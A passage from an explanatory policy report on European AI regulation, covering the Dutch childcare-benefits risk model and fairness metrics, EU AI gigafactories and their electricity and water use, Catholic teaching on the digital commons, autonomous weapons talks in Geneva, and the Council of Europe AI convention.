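- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

They must then notify the supervisory authority of the result. Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authority had made no human rights assessment. An official who had to write down that the model rated foreigners as riskier, and that the office might stop their payments, would have had an obvious reason to consult a lawyer before going ahead. But the article does not require the supervisory authority to approve the assessment, and an office convinced that foreigners cheat more could have completed it and used the model anyway.

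Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The benefits office could not have given one without changing the model or its procedures, because its officials did not know why the model had picked a claim. A parent might still have struggled to use this right, because it covers decisions based on the system's output. The office could have replied that it reclaimed her benefit because of a missing signature, and that the model had only led an official to check her claim.

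Neither article gives parents much protection yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 27 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was also postponed, so a parent could hardly rely on it before December 2027.

If these rules had been in force from 2013, the nationality indicator would probably not have lasted five years. But they would not have prevented the demand for €19,200 over a €300 shortfall, or the decisions to stop benefits for whole groups of people. A rule that everyone who owes more than €3,000 is grossly negligent does not count as AI under the Act, which excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

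### Proxies and conflicting measures of fairness

The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the model's predictions. The office attributed this to better public information and an improved application form. Another possible explanation is that other indicators already carried the same information, in which case the model may have kept giving foreign parents higher risk scores without recording that they were foreign.

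A proxy is an apparently neutral feature that correlates with a protected one, as a postcode may with ethnic origin. A self-learning model can find proxies without anyone intending it. If officials used to check foreign parents more often, they also found more of their mistakes, so foreign families are overrepresented in the examples of incorrect claims that the model learns from. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) criticises a second Dutch system as discriminatory. The student finance agency used it to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents, scoring them on age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Origin was not an indicator, yet students with a migration background came under suspicion more often.

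Amnesty International wants a ban on using nationality, ethnicity and their proxies in this kind of risk scoring. But income, family size and address all correlate with origin to some extent, so a strict ban would leave little data to base a score on. An authority could instead choose which claims to check at random, which treats everyone alike but finds fewer errors per check. To test whether a model contains proxies, the authority must also know the origin of at least some claimants. The AI Act allows the use of sensitive data for such tests under strict conditions.

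Even a careful test may not settle whether a model is fair. In a hypothetical example, a model that does not use nationality assesses 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents. The foreign parents make twice as many mistakes because the form is only in Dutch.

| | Dutch parents | Foreign parents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 100 | 200 |
| Claims the model selects | 160 | 320 |
| Selected claims with errors | 80 | 160 |
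| Selected claims without errors | 80 | 160 |
| Share of selected claims that contain errors | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all errors found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of correct claims selected | 8.9% (80 of 900) | 20% (160 of 800) |

The tax authority can call the model fair because a selected claim is equally likely to contain an error in either group. A foreign mother who filled in everything correctly can object, with equally correct figures, that she was more than twice as likely to be checked as an equally careful Dutch mother.

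Better programming alone cannot remove the conflict. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out how the measures depend on one another. If p is the share of claims with errors, v the share of selected claims that really contain errors, and c the share of errors found, then

share of correct claims selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

This gives 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.8, or 8.9 per cent, for the Dutch parents and 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for the foreign parents. As long as p differs and the model makes some false accusations, keeping both v and c equal across the groups burdens careful parents unequally. The office could require a higher score before it checks a foreign parent, but then it would be using nationality again.

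A ban on discrimination leaves open which of these figures the office must make equal. The choice should depend on what a check does to people. The difference between 8.9 and 20 per cent is tolerable for a while if a check means a short phone call. But if it stops a family's childcare benefit, as it could in the Netherlands, the burden on parents who have done nothing wrong should count most. The office could also translate the form. If foreign parents then made no more mistakes than Dutch ones, a model that kept v and c equal would select the same share of correct claims in both groups.

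## European computing power and the digital commons

The Dutch benefits office could drop the nationality indicator because it had built the model itself. An authority that rents a model from an American company can only request a change or look for another supplier. The bishops want Europe to strengthen its digital capacities and take part in designing AI so that, according to *EU-Bischofskommission*, it can contribute to AI that respects human rights and protects peace. They also want responsible governance of the "digital and technological commons". COMECE's release, as ICN reprinted it, does not define these commons or mention any of the EU's computing projects.

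### What capacity would give Europe

Legislators can forbid certain uses of a model in Europe, but by then its developer has already made many of the choices that shape it, such as which languages it should learn well, which requests it should refuse and how it should answer questions about a contested border. Europeans build few leading models, so they make few of these decisions. They also depend on suppliers' willingness to sell to them. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

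Europe has influence even without its own computing capacity. Its market is large enough that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice. A European developer would not necessarily build what the bishops want, since the head of the French company Mistral was among the business leaders who asked for a pause in the AI Act. With its own capacity, Europe could choose a different design, but a company or government would still have to want that design and pay for it.

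### Where Europe stands

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Private investors put about $109 billion into AI companies in the United States that year, $19 billion in Europe and $9 billion in China, and these sums have risen steeply since.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 per cent. Europe and the rest of the world shared the remaining 10 per cent. The sample covered at most a fifth of global capacity, so the shares are rough. In cloud computing, where customers rent servers over the internet, market analysts at Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 per cent of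 the European market in 2025, while European providers held 15 per cent.

Europe also buys its AI processors mainly from American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, shortly before companies had to comply. Europe has some leverage, because chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce the most advanced processors.

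Europe depends on China in a different way. Chinese developers such as Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. A firm in Turin can download one and run it on its own server, where Alibaba can neither read the firm's data nor switch the model off. But Alibaba chose the training data and decided how the model should treat subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The firm can adjust that treatment with further training if it notices the problem.

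### AI factories and gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, runs the EU's two programmes for building computing power. One programme, the AI factories, consists of centres that give start-ups, researchers and public bodies time on public supercomputers and help them use it. The first seven were due to start work in 2025 and 2026, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports that there were 19 by July 2026, along with 13 smaller "antennas".

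The gigafactories would be much larger, and companies would own and run them. EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven on 30 July 2026. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* sets out the terms, which use Europe's most powerful AI factory as the unit of measurement. That factory has 25,000 high-performance processors, according to Agence Europe.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
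|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Processors in each, first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Processors in each, second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

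If all seven gigafactories go ahead in full, the EU will pay up to €5 billion and the member states will match it. The Commission hopes that private investors will add €20 billion. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028, which has not been adopted yet. For comparison, OpenAI and its partners announced plans in January 2025 to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

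The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but they will not pay for its construction directly. The promise gives the owners a guaranteed income to show to their banks. The EU's promise may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU can commit up to €680 million and the participating states must commit at least as much. In return, public authorities get a guaranteed share of the computing time, and the owners sell the rest.

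The gigafactory programme is behind schedule. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* traces it to InvestAI, a wider investment plan of February 2025 that included €20 billion for gigafactories, and BeBeez reported that the Commission meant to open the official call in the last quarter of that year. The call opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, which EuroHPC then moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed this first extension to a complete lack of offers. The lack of offers was less serious than it sounds, because three weeks remained and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November, EuroHPC gave Lot 1 two more months so governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory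 Consortia* (2026). Construction is to begin in 2027, and each gigafactory must start operating within 18 months of its contract being signed.

EuroHPC has not chosen any sites yet. Spain is backing Móra la Nova, a Catalan town on the Ebro, together with a second site near Madrid. Portugal proposes the port of Sines and has set aside up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Nokia and four other companies want to link four sites, in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia) and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that Germany, Greece and Italy also support plans for the largest hubs.

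Europe would still depend on American hardware even if the programme were completed. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure processors. The tender excludes Chinese companies but admits those from the United States, Britain, Japan and India, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026).

### The planned cloud law and open models

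The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act concerns data centres more generally. The Commission said in its April 2025 action plan that the law should help to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. More data centres would not automatically mean more European control. According to the Commission's own impact assessment, cited by Open Future, data centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with them pay back the investment faster.

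The EU offers much less funding for open models than for gigafactories. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, has been developing open language models for all the EU's official languages since February 2025. Its budget is €37.4 million, less than half of what the EU offers a single Lot 1 gigafactory in the first phase. The AI Act also supports open models by exempting developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

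The bishops want Europe to have a say in how AI is designed. Processors allow Europe to train models, but the people who choose the data and write the training goals have that say.

### Two meanings of "commons"

A commons was originally land or water that a community shared. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Farmers around Valencia, for example, share canal water under their own rules, and a weekly court of farmers settles disputes. Ostrom found that such systems last when it is clear who may use the resource and users help make and enforce the rules. A commons in her sense therefore differs from a resource that anyone may take from without limit.

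The bishops' phrase "digital commons" could mean shared digital resources such as open software, open data and public computing power. These need different kinds of governance. Copying a program doesn't use it up, but somebody has to maintain it. In 2014 researchers discovered a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free software that protected much of the world's web traffic but that only a handful of people maintained. Computing time, however, is limited. An hour that a start-up uses in Bologna is not available to a hospital in Riga, so someone must decide who gets priority.

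On a broader interpretation, the commons also include infrastructure that companies own but the public depends on, such as cloud services and large platforms. Responsible governance would then mean that public authorities set terms for how the owners use it. EU law already does some of this through the Data Act, for instance, which requires cloud companies to let customers move their data to a competitor without undue obstacles.

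Both interpretations can draw on the universal destination of goods, the Catholic principle that God meant the earth's goods for everyone. In an early version of the argument, Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that individuals may own things, because people take better care of what is theirs and quarrel less over it, but that owners should treat the use of their goods as common and share them readily with those in need. In *Centesimus annus* (1991), John Paul II extended the idea of property from land to know-how, technology and skill. Leo XIV goes further in *Magnifica humanitas*, where he includes "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data" among the goods meant for everyone and writes that the ownership of data cannot be left to private hands alone.

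Leo's practical conclusion that the principle requires "universal access to both technologies and the education needed to use them" (quoted in The Catholic Herald, 2026) supports the narrower meaning. Open models fit this requirement well, since a ministry in Nairobi could download one from OpenEuroLLM without asking Brussels for permission. EuroHPC, by contrast, promises its computing power to users who live in the participating countries. The ministry would still need servers and trained staff, so an open model would give it only part of the access Leo calls for.

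His list of goods, however, points to the broader meaning, because most platforms and much technological infrastructure belong to companies. Critics can object that these companies took the risk of building them, and that investors will invest less in new data centres if governments may later change the terms. Catholic teaching takes such concerns seriously, since Leo XIII defended private property in *Rerum novarum*. In *Pope Leo, open source tech champion?*, the Consumer Choice Center, an American advocacy group, acknowledges that some readers may see the encyclical as an attack on intellectual property, but suggests that it could favour open-source technology instead. The pope asks for more than voluntary openness, since he calls for regulation, but he does not ask governments to take over the companies.

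The gigafactories only partly meet the two tests. The public share of computing time could become a commons in the narrower sense if EuroHPC reserves enough of it for universities, small firms and public services. The rest is ordinary commercial capacity. Large American cloud companies may be the main customers at first, and the tender lets them keep control of the services they run there. Open Future quotes the tender's warning that these services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". On the broader interpretation, this is a poor use of public money, although bidders must show how they will bring in more European customers over time.

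### Electricity and water

Leo treats the environment as part of the same principle. In paragraphs 65 to 67, which the Consumer Choice Center quotes, he asks for technology rules that respect the environment, avoid waste and take future generations into account. A Catholic therefore cannot defend a data centre simply by saying its benefits reach everyone.

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres in the EU used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could use 115 by 2030. The 2024 figure is just under 3 per cent of the EU's electricity use, and most of it powered services other than AI. The share is much higher in Ireland, where many American companies have their European data centres. The national statistics office put it at 22 per cent in 2024.

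The seven gigafactories would together contain at least 600,000 processors. If each draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year at full load. That is 15 per cent of what EU data centres used in 2024, but only about 0.4 per cent of the Union's electricity. Europe as a whole could supply that much, but the demand would be harder to meet in the host towns.

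The AI gigafactory planned for Móra la Nova, which has 3,309 inhabitants, would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, according to Alexandre (2026) in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*. The Catalan government approved planning changes for the project on 18 November 2026, a day after it ordered the sale of 132,000 square metres of land to the consortium. Castaño (2026) reports in *Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial* that more than a thousand people had marched against this and other large projects in the area the previous weekend.

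The sharpest dispute is about water. The promoters say the gigafactory will use almost none, while local groups warn that it will use as much in a year as Móra la Nova and neighbouring Móra d'Ebre combined. Opponents now ask why the town council wants a larger water allowance for the industrial estate if the promoters are right.

The gigafactory's water use depends largely on its cooling system. A closed circuit reuses the same water but usually needs more electricity in hot weather. An evaporative system uses less electricity but loses water to the air. If the gigafactory uses as much electricity as 180,000 homes at 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year each, and evaporates 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, a limit that European operators have set themselves for some new sites, it would lose about 250,000 cubic metres of water a year. That is roughly what 6,000 people use at home. The opponents' warning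 is therefore the right order of magnitude for evaporative cooling, while the promoters' claim is plausible for a closed circuit.

Other data centres draw on the same river basin. In April 2025 the *Guardian* and the investigative group SourceMaterial reported that three planned Amazon data centres in Aragon, upstream of Móra la Nova, had permission to use about 756,000 cubic metres of water a year, enough to irrigate 233 hectares of maize. Europe-wide totals for water are less reliable than those for electricity. Since 2024 the EU has required operators of all but the smallest data centres to report how much of each they use.

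EuroHPC requires bidders to follow good practice in energy and water efficiency. A stricter buyer could cap each site's water use and require companies to publish their actual use. It could also prefer cool places with plenty of low-carbon electricity, such as Oulu. Care for creation would then affect where and how Europe builds, without the bishops having to give up their request for more capacity.

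### Whether the capacity is worth its cost

European AI companies have the most direct interest in the gigafactories. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), by the European AI Forum, an association that represents more than 3,000 of these companies, supports the plan so that European businesses, researchers and start-ups do not depend solely on foreign suppliers. For example, a hospital that runs its software on European servers can continue if an American supplier raises its prices or a future US government restricts exports, because the processors already installed would keep running, although replacements might not arrive.

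District officials also hope the gigafactory will replace the nuclear power station at nearby Ascó in the local economy, Tena writes in *Mora la Nova i el tren de la IA*. The station is due to start closing in about four years. Some residents are wary, and critics doubt the promises of jobs. Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded the AI research institute of Spain's national research council, doubts that such projects are viable. In Castaño's (2026) interview, *Ramon López de Mántaras, experto en Inteligencia Artificial*, he compares a gigafactory to a petrochemical plant rather than a car factory. A data centre needs few staff once it is running, whereas a car factory employs thousands of people and supports many nearby suppliers.

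Open Future's main objection is that the EU is betting on demand that may never appear. European companies may prefer to adapt existing models, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. Processors also age quickly, so an underused gigafactory would lose much of its value within a few years. The EU has limited its own risk by buying computing time instead of paying for construction, but it must pay for that time even if few Europeans want to use it.

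The EU has strong reasons to build some public computing capacity, because universities and small firms cannot match the spending of American companies and a sudden loss of foreign services would do great damage. The case for seven gigafactories is weaker while most of the public money is uncertain and American cloud companies may be the first large customers. The EU could build the first phase, publish who uses it and how much electricity and water it consumes, and pay for expansion only where European demand has appeared. To serve the bishops' aims, it should also spend far more than €37 million on open models, since people outside the participating countries can use them too.

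## Autonomous weapons and the European AI treaty: peace, democracy and the rule of law

The processors that train a hospital's model can also train software that finds targets, so European computing power will not serve peace by itself. The bishops want AI to contribute to peace and Europe to lead in international forums. They also want democracy and the rule of law protected. Two sets of negotiations, which the bishops did not choose as examples, show how far Europe has got. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights.

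### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. The operator gives it a target profile, such as the radar signal of an air defence battery or the shape of a tank. The weapon's sensors search an area, its software compares what they detect with the profile, and it strikes when the match is close enough. The operator knows what kind of object the weapon will attack, but not exactly which one, when or where.

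Some weapons that fit this definition are decades old. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves because no sailor could react in time. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control isn't autonomous, however advanced its software. Many drones in Ukraine are partly autonomous. The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and the software steers the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link. The German company Helsing advertises its HX-2 strike drone as able to find and attack targets without a data connection, and adds that a human operator keeps control of critical decisions. A software update could be enough to let drones like this make those decisions without the operator.

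AI can also influence who is killed when a person formally makes the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each name that a program called Lavender proposed as a target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, these officers had too little time to check each name properly, like the examiner who has to confirm 400 marks a day. Rules limited to autonomous weapons might not cover such a program, because it only suggests targets.

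### Leo XIV and the Holy See on AI in war

In paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He argues that moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, so he rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents" that could tell right from wrong more consistently than people. He still wants developers to instil values and sound judgement in AI as far as possible.

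Leo then sets out criteria for military AI. Everyone responsible for a strike must be identifiable, including those who designed, trained and authorised the system. Speed must not be the main consideration in an irreversible decision, and the system must not confuse civilians with fighters. He derives "non-negotiable requirements" from these criteria. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and governments need a shared framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians.

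These demands go beyond good record-keeping, because a log can show which image triggered a strike without showing why the software mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher. Leo also forbids delegating lethal force to "opaque" processes, which could rule out most target recognition based on neural networks if an army relied on it alone. A ship's gun that destroys missiles would probably be allowed, because no decision to kill is delegated to it. Leo accepts that AI can improve defence and protect civilians, and he upholds a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", although he calls the theory of just war outdated.

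Pope Francis had been more direct at the G7 summit in June 2024, when he asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use. *Antiqua et nova* repeated the appeal. The Holy See can press this case itself because it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. COMECE has no seat at the talks and has to work through the EU and its governments.

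### Military AI in EU law

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and lawmakers considered international law better suited to regulating the use of lethal force.

If an army buys a program that recognises people in drone footage, the AI Act does not require its maker to use representative data, document the program or design it for human oversight. If the police borrow the program, even for a single football match, the Act applies to that use and they must make sure the program complies. EU law therefore has more detailed rules on human oversight of AI that marks exams than of AI used in military strikes.

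The soldier is still subject to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. All EU members have also accepted a duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. But these rules do not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon once it is searching for targets.

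The EU has set one limit of its own in the European Defence Fund, which supports joint military research and development with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. The fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing targets and deciding to attack in strikes against humans. It may pay for early warning systems and for defences against such weapons.

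This is a real ban, but it has wide gaps. Lawmakers did not define meaningful control, and on a literal reading a weapon qualifies for funding if control is possible, even if nobody exercises it. The clause covers strikes against humans, so it is unclear whether it applies to a weapon that targets crewed tanks. It also applies only to the fund's money, a little over €1 billion a year, so governments may still develop banned weapons with national money. Member states spent €343 billion on defence in 2024. The fund's rules expire at the end of 2027, so lawmakers will have to decide whether to keep the clause, and they could tighten it without the agreement of Russia or the United States.

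### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which would be a binding addition to the convention. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The parties last banned a new type of weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people.

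Support for negotiations was broad. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) notes that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October, and describes two proposals under consideration before the conference. His later account of the week, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), traces how the text weakened. He favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are evident whatever his position.

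| Date | Proposed text |
|---|---|
| Early October | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (proposal by seven countries) |
| 23 October | 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 (proposal by Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador) |
| 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets, next to weaker alternatives |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
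| 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States have two years to develop the new rules. They left open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the final text no longer mentions prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, describes the talks on a binding treaty as having collapsed. In Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report, a diplomat who took part was slightly more hopeful, saying that a protocol "remains a possibility" and that the mandate is short.

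Russia did the most to weaken the text. It blocked the agenda on the first day and, on the last night, reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have explained that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Washington largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

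The EU is not a party to the CCW and has no vote of its own. Its diplomats have long insisted in joint statements that people must make decisions about lethal force and remain accountable for them. Several member states wanted more than the final text contained. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that proposed a draft treaty within a year, and France, Germany and Italy joined a group of 50 states that asked in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. These governments did roughly what the bishops' call for leadership would require. They failed because the CCW gives Russia a veto.

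### The arguments over a binding ban

Supporters of a ban doubt that machines can reliably tell fighters from civilians. Suppose that 100 fighters are hiding in a town of 10,000 people, and that a recognition program correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters but mistakes 1 per cent of the civilians for fighters. The program would select 95 fighters and 99 civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. A soldier also makes mistakes, but may notice that a man is carrying a pipe or has raised his hands.

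Other arguments would apply even if the program made no mistakes. Leo objects that such weapons reduce their victims to data and lower the threshold for violence, since a government can start a war more easily when it risks none of its own soldiers. Campaigners add that the technology is already spreading. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the coalition Stop Killer Robots, said after the Geneva decision that delay puts civilians at risk. The ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent for the campaigners, because states agreed on it before armies had used such lasers widely.

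Opponents reply that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Some expect machines to obey it better than soldiers do. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge and can hold its fire even if that means being destroyed. He may be right about some future machines, but armies publish too little for outsiders to check. His argument also does not answer Leo's objection, because a machine that never broke the law would still decide who dies.

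Verification is a harder problem because inspectors, who can count missiles, cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. A government that obeyed a ban might therefore face an enemy that secretly broke it. Ukraine also has an immediate reason to want autonomy, because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. A treaty could address the jamming problem by allowing a drone to complete an attack on a target that a person has already chosen.

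In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, as well as those designed or used to attack people. It would limit the types of target, area and duration of use for all others. The proposal would make the weapon in the town example illegal, but would allow one with the same error rates to be used against tanks in open country, where civilians have nothing that looks like a tank. This fits the evidence better than a total ban, which would also outlaw ships' missile defences, and better than existing law, which lets each army decide the degree of human control.

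Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines after the CCW had failed to ban them. More than 160 states joined the treaty, though not the United States, Russia or China. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it because they felt threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could restrain manufacturers and exporters in the countries that joined, but some EU governments might refuse to sign it, or leave it when they felt in danger. If Europe is to lead such a process, its governments will first have to agree on what they would give up even if Russia does not.

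### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all 27 in the EU. Its 2024 framework convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe may join.

The convention's principles resemble the bishops' list. They include human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Governments that join must also prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of the courts, and must protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form their own opinions.

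Suppose an election office uses a program to find voters who have died or moved away, and it wrongly strikes a woman off the register. Under the treaty, if the program significantly affects her rights, she must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and have somewhere to complain. The government must assess such risks throughout the program's life and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. At least one independent body must oversee compliance, and governments report to one another in a Conference of the Parties.

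However, the duties leave governments leeway. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the convention is not meant to create new human rights. Governments may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough, and administrative measures can also count. The woman cannot sue under the convention, though she may have a claim under national law or the older European Convention on Human Rights.

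### Companies, security services and armies

Governments must apply the convention fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, they need only "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU and Norway have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. A social network that promotes false claims about polling stations could therefore be subject to the full set of principles in Norway but only to measures the government considers appropriate in Ukraine.

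Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the treaty's lack of clarity, which matters more because private companies develop and run so much AI. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had called on member states to recognise that the treaty fully applies to companies. The treaty's flexibility made it easier for governments with different legal traditions to sign, but it leaves the most influential developers subject mainly to their own country's law.

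The convention also excludes national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute places defence outside the organisation's remit. Autonomous weapons are therefore covered by neither the AI Act nor the convention. Governments need not apply the convention to the protection of national security either, although such activities must respect human rights law and democratic institutions, according to the European Commission's explanation, published by EU Monitor. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

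The security exemption matters most for democracy. An intelligence service that uses AI to map the contacts of journalists and opposition politicians does more damage to free elections than a faulty voter register, yet it can invoke national security. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union told the Commission not to discuss AI for national security at the Conference of the Parties, because the EU treaties reserve that field for the member states. This limits any European leadership on the rule of law to the less sensitive uses of AI.

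### Signatures, ratifications and the missing Holy See

The European Parliament consented to the convention in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council approved it on 21 April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May. In late October the EU was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified it. The other signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, which signed under President Biden.

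The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Its 27 member states don't count either, since ministers decided that only the EU should become a party. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Even if enough of them ratified this December, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

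The EU was the first to ratify the convention, and so took the lead as the bishops would later ask. It gave up little by ratifying, because it will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Ten weeks after the ratification, the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including those for certain AI systems used in elections and the courts, to December 2027. The delay does not breach the convention, because the convention is not yet in force, but it weakens the example the EU sets for the governments it hopes will follow.

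In 2024, COMECE supported Pope Francis's call for the world's nations to adopt a binding international treaty regulating the development and use of AI "in its many forms". Neither set of negotiations has yet produced such a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention is binding in form, but it does not cover weapons or, in practice, most intelligence work. The Geneva instrument will cover weapons but may not bind any state.

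The Holy See could support the convention by signing it. It joined the negotiations as an observer state, as did ten others, including Japan, Mexico and the United States, and states that took part in drafting may sign without being members of the Council of Europe. More than two years after the convention opened for signature, the Holy See had not signed. Lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason, since Vatican City has had its own AI rules since January 2025. The Holy See's signature would not count toward the three ratifications needed from member states, but Leo could then ask other governments to join a treaty that the Holy See had signed itself.

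## AI at work: the bishops' November 2026 paper on employment

On 9 November 2026, three weeks after publishing the statement, the bishops' commission issued *Building the Future of Work Together*, a reflection paper on employment. COMECE (2026) describes it as a study of how AI, other new technology, an ageing population and the ecological transition are changing work. It makes sixteen recommendations to the EU and its member states, so it is much closer to a legislative programme than the statement's list of eight principles is.

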